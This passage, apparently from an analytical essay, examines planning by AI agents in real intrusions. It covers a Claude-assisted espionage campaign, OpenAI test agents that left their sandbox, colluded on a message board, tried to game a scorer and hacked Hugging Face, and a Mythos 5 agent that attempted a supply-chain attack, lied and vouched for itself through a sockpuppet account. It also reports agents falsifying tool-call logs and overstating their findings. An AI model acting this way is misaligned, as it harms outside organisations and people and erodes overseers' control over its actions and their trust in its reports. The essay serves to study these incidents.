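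AISI's bare objective matches the requirement of a high-level goal almost exactly. The strategy was novel at least in that nobody had planted the route, and perhaps also in that the models worked out their own methods. It is debatable whether the target was hardened enough, given the missing protection and old updates. The weakest match is with "end-to-end", because the setup error let the models skip the first part of the attack. AISI plans to isolate the next version of the network more strictly and to start runs from both outside and inside it, so that it can measure breaking in separately from what follows.

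## What real intrusions and test incidents show

The people who run a real network may notice an agent and respond, and nobody has prepared the network as an exercise. Intrusions and accidents can therefore show how agents behave towards real defenders and bystanders, and whether they keep to limits that nobody enforces. They are weaker evidence about planning, because nobody reruns an intrusion with one step changed and attackers rarely publish their failures. The public also hears only about cases that someone, usually an organisation with a reputation at stake, detected and chose to disclose.

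### An espionage campaign with people at the decision points

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their scaffold split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

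According to Anthropic, the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided when to move from exploring to attacking, whether to use stolen logins to reach further machines, and which data to take. In one example, the model spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, the model spent 2 to 6 hours extracting data from a database, while the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes.

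If the operator's shortest times were paired with the model's shortest, people supplied only about 3% to 5% of the working time in these examples. Anthropic puts their share of total effort higher, at 10% to 20%, but gives no formula for how it divided the effort. Any such percentage is a poor measure of planning, because choosing a target takes a few minutes but determines much of what follows.

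It is also unclear how much of the remaining planning the model did. Anthropic writes that Claude broke complex attacks down into tasks for its sub-agents, but also that the group's own software kept track of the attack, moved it from phase to phase and combined the results. Claude systematically tested stolen logins on the systems it had found and recorded which worked where, which is a form of search that requires little foresight. Anthropic takes the pace of several operations per second as proof that the model worked autonomously, but an ordinary scanning program is just as fast.

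Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally invented them, as agents have also done in tests. It claimed to have logins that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results carefully, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. In its report, Anthropic doesn't say how many of Claude's claims were false.

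Outsiders can verify very little of this account. The report names no victims and includes no logs, network addresses or file signatures that other defenders could compare with their own records. Anthropic could see only how the group used Claude, so the 80% to 90% estimate may not count work that people did elsewhere. The company also has a commercial interest, since the report recommends its models for defence. The campaign is good evidence that an agent can carry out much of a real intrusion under supervision, but it doesn't show that the agent could have chosen the steps without its operators and their software.

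### The attack on Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, agents under test also attacked real organisations without anyone asking them to. The news site Digital Health Insights mentions cases at Meta and at Anthropic, whose models got into the live systems of three organisations. We can learn more about planning from the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, because outside investigators could examine the agents' reasoning.

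METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the work of three people who spent six days at OpenAI. In early July, OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use one specified flaw to take a flag from a program. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken that way, so many agents had an impossible task. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

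OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but many of them left their test environment. About 1,200 found one another on an improvised message board, where they posted over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

The attack grew out of an effort to cheat on the benchmark. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to compute the flag for any task, and they could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and expected a scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify any flag not obtained in the intended way. OpenAI ran no such check, but hundreds of agents spent the next few days looking for ways to get around the one they expected.

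On 9 July, one agent noticed a restricted data set on Hugging Face that contained another model's attempts at a similar benchmark, and asked the board for a login. A day later, an agent called 38148c found working logins exposed on the internet. Early on 11 July, 38148c found a way to make a Hugging Face server reveal unrelated data, and that afternoon another agent ran its own programs there. The agents then spread to other machines. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in.

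METR had a language model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label each agent's reasons for joining, which could be more than one.

| Reason for joining | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Logins or infrastructure to share | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
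| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR did not check these labels in detail. It estimates that about 60% of the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer and about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or records of other attempts, though the two aims were hard to separate.

Most of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't determine, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. By then the agents hadn't found a general way to fool the scorer they imagined.

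### Planning, luck and numbers

The computed flag is among the clearest evidence of planning in these incidents. Agents held back a correct answer because of what they predicted would happen if they used it. No scorer had ever rejected the flag on those grounds, so they weren't reacting to a rejection. Some also warned newcomers not to look at the flag for their own task, because its early appearance in a transcript would give the cheating away.

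Some agents also risked their own scores to collect information that could arrive only after their runs had ended, too late to help them. They set up small programs to report on the scorer once it started, and left the reports on the board for others. One agent considered a more ambitious version, estimated that it would help in under 5% of cases and might ruin its task in over 20%, and removed its program before submitting. The figures were guesses, but the agent weighed the likely benefit against the risk before acting, which many of the security agents in earlier tests failed to do.

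One agent on the board also acted something like a planner. It had a large remaining budget, took over another agent's notes and issued hundreds of assignments. It divided the problem into three approaches: replacing the program under attack with one that could be broken, altering the records of what agents had done, and interfering with the scoring. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to it. Unlike ARTEMIS, whose designers gave it a supervisor, these agents divided the work among themselves. They may have learned to do so in training, since an OpenAI researcher told METR that agents had practised collaborating in certain cases.

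The agents' findings spread quickly. Agents split files into pieces to post them, set up personal mailboxes, and used words such as HOLD and VETO to keep others from interfering with shared work. By 13 July, some were signing their messages cryptographically, after one accidentally impersonated another.

Much of this effort was poorly judged. Agents noticed that their machines sometimes restarted, and they predicted the next wave of restarts from very little data. One persuaded others to hurry their experiments because of a wave that never came. Another gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, then took their silence as consent. The reason for the attack itself was weak, because agents often had no clear idea how access to Hugging Face would help them. The coordinating agent hoped that the company's servers might also run the programs it had to break, and it seemed to lose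 interest when no agent found a connection. The agents could evidently chain together many steps towards gaining access without good reason to think it would be useful.

The number of agents also makes it hard to say what one agent could do alone, so the incident mainly shows what a large group with a shared memory can do. If each of 1,200 independent agents had a one in 500 chance of finding a particular way in, at least one would find it about 91% of the time, and a message board would let the others use the discovery immediately. The real agents weren't independent, and 38148c found both the logins and the first flaw, which suggests more than luck. But it may have worked on Hugging Face for longer than most.

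METR's evidence has weaknesses. Its investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read them. The model made errors that METR didn't notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the removals didn't affect its conclusions except where it notes otherwise.

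In at least 96 transcripts, agents had also falsified the record of a tool call, so that it showed a different command or result from the real one. All the cases METR found were small tests, but they weaken the assumption that a log of tool calls is more trustworthy than the model's own account. The log is more trustworthy only if the agent can't reach the software that keeps it.

### AISI's 122 runs

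Two weeks later, from 25 to 28 July, agents in an AISI test also acted against outsiders. AISI was using seven models to compare two cyber ranges, and had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In ten of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some of them aimed at real people and organisations.

AISI attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two, both from a single run, to GPT-5.6 Sol. The actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) and one of Sol's 35 (3%). This gap may exaggerate the difference between the models because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the actions also came from one agent's sustained activity.

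That agent, running on Mythos 5, tried to get harmful code into a public software project. According to the technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), it had searched GitHub for words related to the exercise and apparently mistook an unrelated project for part of the task. It sent emails under invented names and hid instructions meant to take over other people's coding agents. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that a student in Texas warned the project's maintainer about the code. The agent denied the charge and used a second account to vouch for itself. A summary of its reasoning shows that it planned to wait a few minutes before posting the second comment so that the support would look independent. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

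The delayed comment is a small but clear example of planning, because the agent chose the timing for its expected effect on a reader. The larger plan was unlikely to work, since getting code into the project would have brought the agent no closer to its goal if the project had nothing to do with the range. The agent still continued for about 34 hours, repeatedly changing tactics but keeping the mistaken assumption behind them, as agents also did in several studies of failed attacks.

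AISI has since studied the behaviour in simulations, where it can control the conditions. In September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models.

### Obstacles to plan around, or a misjudged scope

The agents in these incidents may have understood the limits of their task and treated them as obstacles to get around, or they may have misjudged what the task allowed.

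The Hugging Face transcripts mostly support the first. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task, although it checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this. Agents also often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks. Such statements show that the relevant limit was in the text the agents were working from, but they don't prove what caused the agents' actions.

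Other observations fit neither reading well. Many agents seem to have accepted the message board as an authority. One reasoned that it was free to try some stolen logins because nobody on the board had posted a HOLD. When another asked whether it could email the owner of a data set, a third agent, 38148c, vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the agent that had asked obeyed. 38148c had itself found the stolen logins and would find the first flaw the next day. So the agents did observe limits, but not always the ones their users had set.

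AISI's incident better supports the second reading. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it had to go out of scope to solve the task. The company Chaos Labs says in *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* that the instructions listed the networks in scope but not how agents could use the public internet. Willison finds the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and disabled safeguards. But the faulty instructions can't explain every case, because in some runs the agent had what it needed to solve the task as intended and still went out of scope.

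It is harder to tell whether the agent knew that its targets were real people. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent's reasoning that "GitHub is genuinely real", but the agent also seems to have decided that the developers were part of the test. If it did, its lies and attempts to cover its tracks are weak evidence that it knowingly crossed a limit, because deceiving a fictional defender can be a legitimate part of a security exercise. AISI calls its own analysis of this question mixed.

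In the espionage campaign, the operators deliberately caused the misjudgement by telling Claude it was doing authorised testing and showing it only parts of the attack.

Even at Hugging Face, where the first reading is strongest, an agent could knowingly ignore a limit without planning a way around it. A few agents worked out what was blocking them and organised others to remove it. Many of the rest joined an attack already under way, often without much thought about whether it would help with their own task.
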